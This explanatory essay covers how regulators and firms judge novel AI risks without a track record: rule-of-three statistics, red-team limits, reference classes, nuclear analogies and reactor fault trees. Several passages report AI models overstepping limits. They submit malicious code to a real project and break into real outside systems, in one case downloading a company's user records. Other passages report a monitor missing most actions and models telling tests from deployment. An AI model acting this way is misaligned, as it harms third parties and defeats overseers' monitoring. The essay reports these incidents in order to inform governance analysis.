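# Governing new AI risks without precedent: how regulators and firms decide when there is no track record

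## What a track record shows, and what decision-makers use without one

Safety regulation usually relies on experience. An aviation authority can consult decades of accident reports, and a drug regulator can ask for trial results. Both use a track record, which is the observed successes and failures of a system or of sufficiently similar systems. A new technology has no track record, but somebody still has to decide whether to allow it. This was once the difficulty with nuclear reactors and genetically engineered bacteria, and it is now the difficulty with frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time. Developers replace these models every few months with versions that can do things no earlier system could.

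In 2025 several AI companies tested new models, could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons, and released them with additional safeguards. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe these releases in the *International AI Safety Report*, a research review advised by experts from more than 30 countries and international bodies. Nobody had counted how often novices with such models succeed, so the companies had no success rate to consult.

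A different kind of failure turned up in July 2026, in a cybersecurity exercise run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models. During the exercise, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project. The institute could not say how far the model had mistaken the situation for a fictional one, but it said the behaviour was "possible, sustained, and new".

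### Two meanings of precedent

A precedent is an earlier decision that someone cites as a reason to decide a later case the same way. In common-law courts, its force depends on where it came from. A court must follow a binding precedent. For example, a federal trial court in the United States has to apply the rulings of the Supreme Court and of the appeals court for its region. A persuasive precedent, such as a ruling from another region or country, is one the court may follow if it finds the reasoning good.

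Outside the courts, precedent mostly means what people allowed last time. An official who approved a device last year will find it awkward to refuse a similar one this year on the same evidence. A company that released one model after a given set of tests can point to those tests when asked what the next model needs. Past decisions can influence both of them even if no law requires them to be consistent. The companies that released models with extra safeguards in 2025 set this kind of precedent, whether or not they meant to.

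Following such precedents is reasonable because consistency is fair to applicants and saves work. But a precedent shows only what was decided, while a track record shows how the decisions turned out. If the first approval was based on a guess, the tenth is based on the same guess unless someone has counted the failures since.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose a system runs *n* times without failing, that the trials are independent, and that each carries the same unknown chance of failure *p*. The probability of a completely clean run is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest failure rate that still fits the evidence, statisticians commonly look for the value of *p* at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

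(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. This approximation, called the rule of three, gives the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. After 300 trials without a failure, the bound is 1%. If the true rate were 1%, about one in twenty batches of 300 trials would still have no failures. The true rate may be far lower than 1%, or zero, but 300 trials are too few to tell.

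In the 1990s, some surgeons who had taken up keyhole operations were reporting no deaths or no complications. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) asked surgeons who saw a complication rate of zero to calculate 3/*n*, where *n* is the number of patients. This gives the 95% upper confidence limit on the true rate, and they said it works for more than 30 patients. The limit falls slowly, so getting it down to one in a million takes three million trials without an adverse event. This is also why proving a self-driving car safe takes so many miles.

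Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the same calculation to red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke a model into harmful behaviour. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. A model that produces nothing harmful in response to them could still have a harm rate of 0.57%, or one in 174. If its true rate were one in a thousand, it would pass the whole set 59% of the time. A model that misbehaves on one prompt in a hundred has less than a 5% chance of getting through 299 prompts without misbehaving, so a clean result is good evidence against common failures but hardly any evidence against rare catastrophic ones.

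The formula also requires *n*, which is often hard to determine from published results. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined zero and near-zero results from several AI developers. OpenAI's figure came from repeated attempts at a single task, and Anthropic's came from a set of tasks with thirty attempts at each. Neither provides a count of independent trials to use as *n*. When a developer reports only "0%", without the number of trials, readers can't apply the formula at all.

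Even an accurate count of prompts can make a model look better than it is, because test designers often write many prompts from one template, and a model that handles one tends to handle the others. With 25 prompts per template and a modest correlation of 0.1 between them, Kaur's correction divides the effective number of trials by 3.4. The 520 prompts then carry about as much information as 150 independent ones, and the upper bound rises to roughly 2%.

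The opposite mistake is to treat the upper bound as the best estimate. Suppose a hospital is comparing an established operation, with complications in 2% of several thousand patients, against a new one that has gone well in all 50 of its cases. The rule of three puts the upper bound on the new operation's complication rate at 6%. A manager who enters 6% in the comparison "to be safe" will reject the new operation even though it has had no complications. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that such caution can backfire, and recommends starting from everything already known about the risk and updating from there. That is sound advice when people agree on the starting point. With a new kind of AI system they usually don't, and much of what regulators use in place of a track record is a way of supplying that starting point.

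### Resemblance and detection

The bound holds for future use only if future use resembles the trials. Kaur shows with an extreme case how much depends on this. Take a harm that occurs only on requests which the test almost never includes and users almost always send. The test comes out clean, and the model fails nearly every time in service. Real tests are not that bad, but the gap is measurable: prompts in two popular red-teaming sets were about three times as similar to one another as to a sample of 9,089 real user queries. (Those were ordinary queries. The test prompts may sit closer to what real attackers write, and Kaur knew of no large public collection of attacks to compare them with.)

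Small differences in wording matter too. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) compared 25 versions of each harmful query, all reworded by a language model, and found that rewording alone could shift the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. Estimates pooled over many queries approximated the risk on unseen queries much better.

Small tests can also miss rare failures. A model that fails once in a million requests will almost certainly pass a test of 300, but will fail about a thousand times in its first billion requests. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate how likely each test query is to produce the bad behaviour, measure how the highest of these probabilities grow as they add queries, and extrapolate to as many as a thousand times more queries than they tested. This partial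 remedy cannot make up for test queries that are unlike the real ones.

The bound also assumes that somebody would have noticed a failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for people who assess medical studies, recommends checking how thoroughly researchers looked for adverse events when they report none, and how many patients they followed for how long. If monitoring catches only a fraction *d* of failures, a clean record limits the rate of detected failures to 3/*n*, and the true rate to 3/(*nd*). After 300 clean trials, the limit on the true rate is 2% if monitoring catches half of all failures. If it catches only 1 in 100, the limit is 100%, which means the record doesn't rule out any failure rate.

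A track record can omit incidents that nobody has detected, as an example Anthropic published in September 2026 shows. Its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real outside systems in four incidents during cybersecurity exercises. The company found three in a July scan. In August it found the fourth, which dated from January, in a batch of transcripts the scan had missed, so the record had been incomplete for about seven months. Anthropic also replayed the most serious incident, which involved Mythos 5, to one of its existing monitors, which flagged only about 1% of the model's actions. When the company removed the model's written reasoning, which kept describing the environment as a simulation, the figure rose to about 50%. AISI treats its own counts of cheating by models as lower bounds because its monitor may miss some.

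Both conditions are even harder to meet for AI models, because the models keep changing. Anthropic built a simulated version of the exercises and ran several models through it. Claude Opus 4.7 took at least one severely harmful action in 22% of runs, Opus 4.8 in 39%, Mythos 5 in 82% and the next version, Mythos 5.1, in 33%. Anyone relying on the older models' record would have badly underestimated Mythos 5's rate, while Mythos 5's record would have led them to overestimate its successor's. Mythos 5's jump probably came in part from a late decision by Anthropic, which chose between two versions of the model and picked the one whose training left out exercises that reward a model for accepting failure when a task is impossible. Bengio and colleagues also report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so their behavior in a trial may not match their behavior in deployment.

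### Choosing the reference class

To use a track record, a decision-maker has to choose which past cases belong in it, known as the reference class. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach pointed out in 1949 that a single event belongs to many reference classes, which yield different probabilities, in a passage quoted in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026). The choice is hardest for one-off events. *Reconciling Heterogeneous Effects in Causal Inference* (2024) says that in practice people group such an event with "similar" ones, measure how common the outcome is in that group, and assign that figure to the event. Nearly all the judgement in this method is in deciding which events count as similar.

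The estimated chance that a Claude model will attack a real outside system depends on which transcripts are counted. Anthropic's July scan covered about 141,000 transcripts, all from cybersecurity tests in which the company thought the model could have reached the internet. It found three incidents, or one in 47,000. After discovering a fourth, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts of all kinds and found no further case as serious. Four incidents in 481 million is one in 120 million, a rate about 2,500 times lower.

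If we narrow the class again, to unsolvable exercises with what looks like an open internet connection, the relevant figure is the simulation's 82% for Mythos 5. It measures something different from the earlier figures, because it covers several kinds of harmful action and Anthropic's automated tester was actively trying to provoke them. Still, a person about to run such an exercise with Mythos 5 should pay most attention to this figure, and would be falsely reassured by the figure of one in 120 million.

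*A Unifying Perspective* also argues that the reference-class problem is a problem only for those who think each event has a single true probability. Even if that is right philosophically, a regulator who has to write one number into a licence must still choose a reference class, and a firm with a product to sell has an incentive to propose the widest one.

### Acting early and acting late

Policymakers who lack a good track record can wait for strong evidence, but people may be harmed in the meantime. If they instead act early on weak evidence, they may lock in rules that are ineffective or even harmful. Bengio and colleagues call this choice the "evidence dilemma". AI makes it harder because the best systems improve noticeably from month to month, while a major law usually takes years to draft, negotiate and put into effect. The debate over "evidence-based AI policy" is also about how much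 proof a rule should need.

Kaur quantifies the trade-off between releasing an unsafe model and delaying a safe one. If the first mistake is *L* times as bad as the second, a decision-maker who wants to minimize expected losses should release only once the odds that the model is unsafe are 1/*L* or less. A regulator who thinks an unsafe release is 100 times as bad as a needless delay, and who starts from even odds, needs 915 clean prompts to tell a model with a 1% harm rate from one with a 0.5% rate. Telling a 0.01% rate from a 0.005% rate takes 92,097.

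*L* depends largely on what people can undo. Some AI developers publish a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, and nobody can recall the copies afterwards. Because a mistaken release is permanent, there is a strong case for acting before the evidence is in. A company that runs a model on its own servers can withdraw it, so waiting is less risky. That advantage shrinks over time because, as Bengio and colleagues point out, once many sectors depend on a few models, fixing a fault after deployment disrupts their operations.

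Rules also differ in how easily they can be reversed. A rule that lapses after two years, or that an agency can revise on its own authority, does limited damage if it turns out to be wrong. A statute that firms have built compliance departments around may remain in force for decades after the reasons for it have gone. If the harm is permanent and the rule is easy to change, acting too late is worse than acting too soon. The reverse is true if a firm can quickly repair the harm and the rule will be hard to change. When both the harm and the rule are hard to undo, reversibility doesn't favor either choice, and the decision-maker has to weigh how bad and how likely each outcome is.

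Zhang (2025), in *Nirvana AI Governance*, argues against hasty regulation. Zhang says policymakers compare a flawed present with an imaginary world free of risk, when they should compare it with what their rule would bring about, including its drawbacks. Zhang's example is Article 4 of China's 2023 measures on generative AI, which Zhang reads as a zero-risk standard so strict that chatbots would refuse ordinary requests and users would lose answers they wanted. Zhang doesn't measure that loss, but the demand for a fair comparison is reasonable. The same comparison should apply to waiting, which also has drawbacks. Zhang also expects market pressure to make companies reduce risks unprompted, especially where users can see the improvement. That is least plausible for rare harms to third parties, where Bengio and colleagues find the incentive to invest in safety weakest.

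### Proxies and edge cases

Danger is hard to measure, so regulators who decide to act usually base their rules on a proxy, something easy to measure that stands in for what they care about. Some AI rules use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, as a proxy for how dangerous the model might be. This proxy becomes less reliable when developers improve a model by using more computation on each answer instead of in training.

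Rules also have edge cases, which are situations they cover but their writers did not foresee, or situations they narrowly miss but their writers would have wanted to cover. The instructions in Anthropic's four incidents told the model that it had no internet access and did not specify which systems it was allowed to attack, but a configuration error left the connection open. After failing to break into its fictional target, Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company with a nearly identical name and downloaded its users' records.

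Regulators and firms without a track record have used analogies with older technologies, accident rates calculated in advance, structured arguments for safety, precautionary levels of containment, and proxies. They have also approved products because they resembled ones already approved, gathered experience in stages, followed their own earlier decisions, and required companies to disclose what they know.

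## Borrowing from nuclear control: what the analogy carries over to AI

Because AI has no track record, policymakers often turn to the record of nuclear technology. In May 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told the US Senate that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) was a precedent for regulating AI. The agency, founded in 1957, promotes civilian nuclear power and inspects states to check that they are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. The essay *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory for the regulation of artificial intelligence?* by Röhrlich, a historian of the agency, starts from Altman's testimony.

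Nuclear control has worked better than many people expected. President Kennedy feared that as many as 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Vermeer (2024) notes in the RAND report *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* that only ten countries have ever acquired them, and one of those, South Africa, dismantled its own. It is hard to say how much inspectors contributed, because we can't see how the Cold War would have gone without them. But supporters of an "IAEA for AI" infer that if inspection helped to contain one dangerous technology, it could help to contain another.

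### What researchers take from nuclear history

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear case. Hatz searched two academic databases, a preprint server and the web for articles and reports in English, then checked their reference lists for more. Each work had to be mainly about AI's risks or governance and draw explicitly on nuclear history, theory or institutions. Hatz left out works that barely engaged with a nuclear case, made no recommendations, or only proposed extending existing treaties to AI weapons. These rules suit a collection of lessons, but they probably exclude most people who looked at nuclear history and found nothing to use, so the size of the collection is not evidence that the analogy works.

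Hatz sorts the works into four problem areas. Some study the early years, when physicists knew a bomb was possible but nobody had built one. Leo Szilard tried to persuade fellow physicists to keep their fission research secret, with limited success at best. Later, Soviet spies penetrated the Manhattan Project despite its security. The philosopher Toby Ord concludes from this that AI developers should not put off safety research until just before they build very powerful systems, because their ideas would leak, rivals would be close behind, and they would have little time left for the research.

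Work in the second area, international security, borrows ideas about rivalry between states. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues adapt mutual assured destruction, the theory that two nuclear powers will not attack each other because both would be destroyed. In their version, "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", a state holds back from seeking dominance through AI because its rivals could attack the infrastructure it depends on. The third area is international institutions and treaties, where the IAEA is the most common model. In the fourth, domestic safety regulation, researchers look at how reactor regulators make operators prove that a plant is safe, who pays after a disaster, and how the industry learns from accidents.

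Early works comparing AI with nuclear control tended to study the 1940s, while more recent ones look at later treaties and inspections. Hatz suggests that AI may be developing so fast that the most relevant comparison changes before researchers finish studying it.

### How an argument from analogy works

An argument from analogy starts from a familiar case, the source, and draws a conclusion about a new one, the target. It has three steps:

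1. In the source, certain features caused a certain outcome.
2. The target has the same features.
3. So the target will probably have the same outcome, unless something else about it gets in the way.

A likeness between two things, however striking, supports a conclusion only if it helped cause the outcome. Most mistakes come from skipping the first step and assuming that the likeness explains the outcome.

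*AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024), a critique in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, lists ten similarities and ten differences between AI and nuclear weapons. For example, both pose catastrophic risks, have military uses and set off arms races. Similarities like these are good reasons to want control over AI, but they have no bearing on whether inspectors could enforce it. A more useful similarity, which the paper discusses separately, is that making a bomb and training an advanced model both require scarce physical inputs.

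*Thinking in Time* (1986), by the political scientist Richard Neustadt and the historian Ernest May, recommends that officials write down how two situations are alike and how they differ before drawing a lesson from the comparison. One of its cases is the swine flu scare of 1976, when a soldier at Fort Dix in New Jersey died of a virus that seemed related to the one behind the 1918 pandemic. The US government set out to vaccinate the whole population, and more than 40 million people had the injection. The pandemic never came, and officials stopped the programme after some recipients developed a rare form of paralysis. A list of differences from 1918 would have included the fact that the virus had not spread beyond the base, and that doctors now had antibiotics for the pneumonia that often follows flu.

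The exercise lists entries without weighting them. How much each should count depends on the causal story in the first step, so it helps to write that story down too.

### Testing the proposal for an AI inspectorate

In the proposal for an AI inspectorate, AI chips are the counterpart of fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that a bomb needs. To test this analogy, we first need to know why inspectors can keep track of uranium.

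Natural uranium contains about 0.7% of the isotope uranium-235, which sustains a chain reaction. Most power reactors need 3% to 5%, and bomb-makers generally want about 90%. Enrichment plants raise the percentage, usually with long rows of centrifuges. Inspectors can weigh the uranium that enters and leaves, and can measure how enriched it is from the radiation it gives off. They then check the operator's books with a sum:

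material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

The gap between recorded and measured material is never exactly zero, because instruments have errors, but a large gap needs an explanation. The IAEA treats 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as roughly the amount at which it can no longer rule out a bomb. Enrichment also leaves traces, so inspectors wipe surfaces in a plant and analyse the dust. A few particles can show that the operator has enriched uranium further than it declared.

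Until 1991 inspectors mostly checked the material that governments declared. This system was good at catching a government that took uranium from its declared stock, but its designers had not planned for one that tried to make a separate stock in secret. Iraq declared its material and let inspectors in while running a secret enrichment programme that came to light only after the Gulf War. In 1997 the agency adopted a model agreement that gives inspectors access to more places and more information.

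Uranium inspection works because a bomb needs a physical ingredient that is hard to make, leaves traces, and can't be taken without depleting the stock. Chips share some of these features, but a trained model's weights share almost none.

| | Enriched uranium | AI chips | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can inspectors count it? | Yes, by weight | Yes, one by one | Only the copies they know about |
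| Does it leave traces? | Radiation and dust | No radiation, though a large data centre uses a lot of power | Hardly any |
| How many can make it? | Few countries | Few companies, for the most advanced chips | Anyone with a copy can make more |
| How much is dangerous? | An amount that physics largely fixes | Less as training methods improve | One copy |
| Does theft leave a gap? | Yes | Yes | No |

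The strongest argument for focusing on chips concerns their supply. Girish Sastry and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, argue that governments can control chips in a way they can't control data and algorithms, because chips are tangible and their supply chain is concentrated. According to Klyman and Piliero, the United States and China control more than two-thirds of the world's supply of computing power needed to build AI models. Mauricio Baker, whose work Hatz also reviews, studied how states verify nuclear arms treaties. He thinks verifying an AI treaty could become about as manageable if inspectors focus on hardware and governments develop the methods early.

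Inspectors would still learn less from counting chips than from measuring uranium. A sample of uranium shows how close it is to bomb grade, but a chip looks the same whether it is training a model to design medicines or one to design nerve agents. Inspectors would need some record of what the chips had computed. Some data centres might also go undeclared, as some of Iraq's nuclear sites did. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that chips are harder to detect than uranium because they are not radioactive.

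The amount of hardware that matters also changes as training methods improve. Suppose a training run takes 10^26 arithmetic operations, and each chip can sustain 4 × 10^14 a second. In 100 days one chip performs about 3.5 × 10^21 operations, so the run takes about 29,000 chips. A site that size is hard to hide. If better methods cut the computation to a tenth, about 2,900 chips would be enough. Bomb designers can also learn to use less material, but physics limits how much less. An AI inspectorate would have to keep lowering its equivalent of the 25 kg threshold, and each reduction would give it many more sites to inspect.

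The analogy fails once training is over, because model weights can be copied. If a thief takes 5 kg of uranium from a plant, its inventory will be 5 kg short, but a developer whose weights are copied still has the originals, so an inventory would show nothing missing. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. When a developer publishes the weights, anyone can download them. Klyman and Piliero add that users can cheaply remove a model's safeguards by training it a little further on dangerous data.

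The closest nuclear counterpart to a model's weights may be the blueprint for a bomb, which spies can also copy without anything going missing. But someone who steals a blueprint still needs uranium and factories to build the bomb, while someone who steals weights needs only enough chips to run the model, far fewer than it took to train it.

The analogy supports an agency with a narrower role than its name suggests. Inspectors could plausibly count large stocks of advanced chips and watch for very large training runs, but the nuclear record gives little reason to think they could keep track of a dangerous model once it existed.

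### The critics and Hatz's reply

Critics of the analogy usually say that AI is general-purpose, digital and in private hands. Because AI is digital, controlling model weights would not work. The other two objections have more to do with how much inspection would cost and who would be subject to it.

Klyman and Piliero contrast AI with nuclear technology, where they see hard lines between peaceful and military use. A country can run power stations without enriching uranium to bomb grade, but a model that helps chemists find medicines might also help a terrorist make a neurotoxin. Röhrlich thinks this contrast overstates how clear the nuclear lines are. Most crises over the spread of nuclear weapons, she writes, were disputes about where the line lay, and governments drew it through negotiation. The physics supports her, because a plant that has enriched uranium enough for a power reactor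 has already done most of the work of getting it to bomb grade. Even so, negotiators had a number to argue about, the percentage of uranium-235, and nobody has an equally good number for how dangerous a model is.

A strict limit on chips would also burden many people who pose no danger, because AI has many uses. Few businesses outside the nuclear industry need enriched uranium, but hospitals, banks and universities all want computing power.

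Private ownership is easier to deal with. Governments controlled the most dangerous nuclear technology from the start, but in 2023 they built only two notable machine-learning models while companies built 51, by Klyman and Piliero's count. The IAEA makes its agreements with states, and an AI agency could do the same if each state took responsibility for its own companies. As a precedent, Klyman and Piliero cite the Outer Space Treaty, which holds countries responsible for what their companies do in space.

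Röhrlich thinks the atomic bombings did less to bring governments to agreement than critics suggest when they object that AI has had no Hiroshima. The IAEA was founded more than a decade after the bombings, and several people involved doubted that anyone could stop the spread of nuclear weapons. When President Eisenhower proposed the agency in 1953, he also wanted to legitimise nuclear technology and turn attention from its military uses to its peaceful ones. The resulting system was the one states would accept, not the most foolproof one available. Vermeer notes that by sharing nuclear technology, Eisenhower's initiative, Atoms for Peace, probably sped up the spread of nuclear weapons, even though it also produced much of the system that now restrains that spread. An AI agency that promised its members access to advanced models could repeat this problem.

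Hatz accepts that nuclear technology and AI differ in many ways but replies that much of the research comparing them doesn't depend on a close likeness. Hatz describes three ways such research uses nuclear history. The first is as a source of concepts, such as deterrence, for describing rivalry over AI. The second is as a source of warnings. In 1946 the United States presented the Baruch Plan, which would have handed dangerous nuclear activities to an international body. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance, and according to one study in the review, rivals are likely to reject AI proposals that lock in one country's lead. The third is to widen the range of policies that people will discuss. Because statesmen once considered giving up control of the most powerful weapon they had, a proposal for international control of computing power is harder to dismiss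 as fantasy.

This is a good defence of studying nuclear history, but it doesn't help the case for the inspectorate, which depends on close likeness. It also slightly overstates its point about warnings. "The Baruch Plan failed, so a similar AI plan will fail" is an argument from analogy and needs a shared cause, in this case that a great power won't agree to permanent inferiority. The argument therefore requires today's governments to resemble those of 1946, though chips need not resemble uranium. A precedent like the Baruch Plan can widen the discussion by showing that people once took an idea seriously, but the plan never came into force, so it has no track record.

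### Starting from a different technology

Nuclear technology is only one possible analogy for AI. *AI is Like…*, a survey by the legal think tank LawAI, collects 55, and each suggests different rules. Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, call this the "analogy trap". Regulators who see AI as a product want safety checks before it goes on sale, while those who see it as a platform turn to rules on content and personal data. Bitcoin and other digital assets were similarly fitted into several existing categories in the United States. They count as property for tax purposes and as commodities for one regulator, and they can also be securities if they meet a legal test. *The Digital Gorilla* proposes instead treating some AI systems as a new kind of social actor alongside people, states and enterprises, but this is also an analogy and needs the same scrutiny as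 the others.

Vermeer compares AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. For each, he asks whether it posed security or safety risks, whether it had both military and civilian uses, how hard it was for newcomers to compete, and whether there were physical assets to control. A nuclear-style agency might suit AI that is very dangerous, takes great resources to build, and relies on hardware that inspectors can monitor. If AI does not rely on such hardware, Vermeer expects the nuclear model to be of limited use.

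Encryption is a less encouraging precedent for control. For about two decades the US government classed strong encryption products as munitions and restricted their export. The products were mostly software and mathematics, and determined users abroad still obtained them. Some evidence suggests that American firms lost sales to foreign competitors. Engineers also built deliberately weak "export-grade" encryption into technical standards, and researchers were still finding related security holes in 2023. Vermeer warns policymakers to be wary of any scheme that depends heavily on controlling the distribution of software or model weights. Analogies for the same AI system can therefore support opposite recommendations, depending on whether they concern its chips, which resemble uranium, or its weights, which resemble encryption.

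Someone who used the internet as the analogy would recommend lighter regulation. The US government paid for much of the early research, then left private bodies to set the technical standards. Vermeer would consider this model only for AI that poses minimal risks, but it is hard to know in advance which AI that is. In his comparison, he marks the internet "no" for security and safety risks because almost nobody foresaw them at the start. He links this to the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, people can easily change it but can't see what harm it will do, and by the time they can see the harm, changing it is difficult and expensive.

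For AI that is both dangerous and easy to build, Vermeer looks to genetic engineering, where scientists agreed on limits among themselves before governments imposed any. The laboratory containment levels that grew out of this have inspired similar levels for AI. Self-regulation worked in the 1970s, when the researchers were few and the questions were mostly technical. It worked less well in 2018, when a scientist in China announced the first gene-edited babies, which he had created against the rules and with the knowledge of colleagues who did not stop him. In 2023, an open letter asked AI developers to pause their largest training runs for six months. Vermeer says developers promptly ignored it, including many who had signed it.

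*Lessons from the Past for Regulating AI* (2024), a working paper from George Washington University, draws on commercial flight, biotechnology and the internet to ask whether AI needs a new regulatory framework. In 1986 the US government decided that biotechnology did not need one, and divided the new products among the agencies that already regulated food, drugs, pesticides and plants. The equivalent for AI would be to leave medical models to the medical regulator and trading models to the financial one. This has obvious attractions, but no regulator would be responsible for a general-purpose model before it is put to a particular use.

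The history of airline regulation, by contrast, shows that a government can regulate an industry's safety without deciding who may compete in it. From 1938 federal officials decided which routes American airlines could fly and what fares they could charge. In 1978 Congress voted to phase out these controls but kept the safety rules. An agency that rationed chips would find it hard to regulate safety without also influencing who could compete.

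### Whether metaphors change policy preferences

If the choice of analogy changes which policies people support, a bad one could do harm even when nobody builds an argument on it. In the best-known experiments on this question, reported in *Metaphors We Think With*, people read about crime as either a beast or a virus. The choice of metaphor changed the share who favoured tougher enforcement by 18 to 22 percentage points, while the gap between men and women, or between Republicans and Democrats, was only 8 or 9 points.

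Later results are mixed. *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?* added a group who read a version without a metaphor. In its first experiment, with about 250 people, everyone moved towards enforcement after reading about crime, and the metaphor made no difference. *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape* then found the effect again in two experiments, and *A German-language replication study analysing the role of figurative speech in reasoning* found it too. The German study cites evidence that metaphors have less influence on people who know the subject well. If so, metaphors may sway experienced officials less than the public.

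For AI, the most direct evidence comes from an experiment in a nationally representative US survey, reported in *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, 2021). Respondents answered questions about developing, funding and banning AI. Those who read a passage presenting AI as social progress supported it more than those who read one presenting it as a Pandora's box. Pictures, including menacing film robots, had no effect on their own but changed the effect of the text. However, the passages differed in more than metaphor, since one was optimistic about AI and the other was not.

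The FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) reports three surveys totaling 7,867 US adults, in which some participants read a short message and a control group read nothing. Compared with the control group, a message describing AI as an "echo" of powerful people's interests raised agreement by 6.5% that biased generative AI causes harm. A message that said AI "amplifies" bias shifted beliefs about bias by about 4%. The surveys also asked about policies, such as independent audits of training data, but the institute based its recommendations only on changes in belief. Because the control group had no message to read, the effects could come from the information in the messages as much as from the metaphors.

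The metaphors people choose for AI are also related to their attitudes toward it. Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025), in *From tools to thieves*, asked more than 12,000 Americans to complete the phrase "AI is like". The answers accounted for about a fifth of the variation in how much people trusted AI and were willing to use it. This correlation doesn't show that the metaphors shape attitudes, since someone who already distrusts AI may call it a thief for that reason.

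*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) is the only one of these experiments to use a nuclear comparison. It mainly tested whether describing AI in human terms changes people's views. Twelve of the 13 measures gave evidence of little or no effect, and the other was inconclusive. A separate group of 97 people read articles about catastrophic risks, including a warning that AI might soon rival the power of nuclear weapons. Afterwards they were more negative about AI's effect on society and had less confidence in safety testing. But the articles contained many other warnings, and the survey had no question about which policies people wanted. To isolate the effect of the nuclear analogy, researchers would have to give two groups the same facts about AI, add the comparison for only one of them, and ask both whether they want an inspectorate.

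## Estimating accidents before any have happened: the 1975 reactor study

AI policymakers can also look to nuclear power for an attempt to calculate the risk of an accident that had never happened. In the early 1970s the United States was licensing dozens of commercial reactors. Their worst plausible accident was a core melt, in which the fuel loses its cooling water, overheats and melts, and may release radioactive material. By 1975 water-cooled commercial reactors of the standard American type had run for about 200 reactor-years (one reactor-year is one reactor operating for a year) without a core melt. The rule of three puts the 95% upper bound on their rate of core melts at 3/200, or one in 67 reactor-years. The industry expected to have 100 reactors by about 1980, and the clean record could not rule out an average of one melt every eight months in a fleet that size.

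The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, published a much lower estimate that October. Its *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), often called WASH-1400, put the rate at one in 20,000 reactor-years. The operating record of whole reactors was far too short to show this, so the study team calculated the figure from the failure rates of pumps, valves and human operators, which did have track records.

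### Earlier guesses

The study began under the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated nuclear power until Congress dissolved it in 1974. In *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, the NRC's historian Wellock (2021) recounts that the AEC's previous estimates had been little better than guesses. A 1957 report for the agency found that a severe accident could kill 3,400 people. After polling experts, the AEC put the chance of such an accident at about one in a million per reactor-year, but admitted that nobody would ever know the exact figure. When it updated the report in the mid-1960s, one contractor concluded that major accidents would happen at most once in 500 reactor-years. A second estimate ranged from one in 100 million to one in 10 quadrillion. The AEC's regulatory staff thought these estimates useless, and the agency did not publish them.

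Manufacturers and regulators also disagreed about how often a reactor would fail to shut down in an emergency. General Electric put the odds at less than one in 400 trillion, while AEC staff thought shutdown systems failed about once in 1,000 attempts. A consultant also arrived at one in 1,000 after allowing for the possibility that a single cause, such as an electrical fire or a manufacturing defect, would disable all the backups at once. Such a defect had already disabled the shutdown relays at a reactor in West Germany.

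AEC leaders hoped a better calculation would supersede the 1957 report. In 1972 they recruited Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who warned them to expect "a significant lack of precision". About 60 people worked on the study over three years, and it cost about $4 million.

### Event trees and fault trees

An event tree starts with a problem, such as a leak in a cooling pipe, and branches wherever a safeguard either works or fails. Each path through the tree ends in a safe shutdown or a core melt. A fault tree works backwards from the failure of one safeguard to its possible causes, down to individual parts whose failure rates engineers know from experience. The fault trees supply the probabilities for the branches of the event tree.

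Suppose a reactor springs a leak once in 100 years, and either of two emergency pumps can replace the lost water. The core melts only if both pumps fail. A pump can fail for three reasons: its motor breaks down (6 times in 1,000), a valve sticks (3 in 1,000) or its power supply fails (1 in 1,000). Any one of these stops the pump, and because the probabilities are small, we can add them to get its chance of failure, about 0.01.

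If each pump has its own power supply and the failures are independent, the chance that both fail is 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.0001. Multiplying by the frequency of leaks gives the rate of core melts:

0.01 × 0.0001 = 0.000001 per year, or one in a million reactor-years

Now suppose both pumps share one power supply. Each pump is as reliable as before, but a power failure stops both. The chance of losing both is the chance of a power failure plus the chance that both fail for other reasons:

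0.001 + (0.009 × 0.009) ≈ 0.00108

The rate of core melts rises almost 11-fold, to one per 93,000 reactor-years. Adding a third pump to the shared supply barely lowers it.

| | Separate power supplies | One shared supply |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that any one pump fails | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| Core melts with two pumps | 1 in 1,000,000 reactor-years | 1 in 93,000 reactor-years |
| Core melts with three pumps | 1 in 100,000,000 reactor-years | 1 in 100,000 reactor-years |

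Engineers call this a common-cause failure. It is easy to miss because testing the pumps one at a time would give the same results for both designs. Many common causes are also harder to spot than a shared cable, such as a technician making the same mistake when servicing both pumps. The NRC study has an appendix on such failures.

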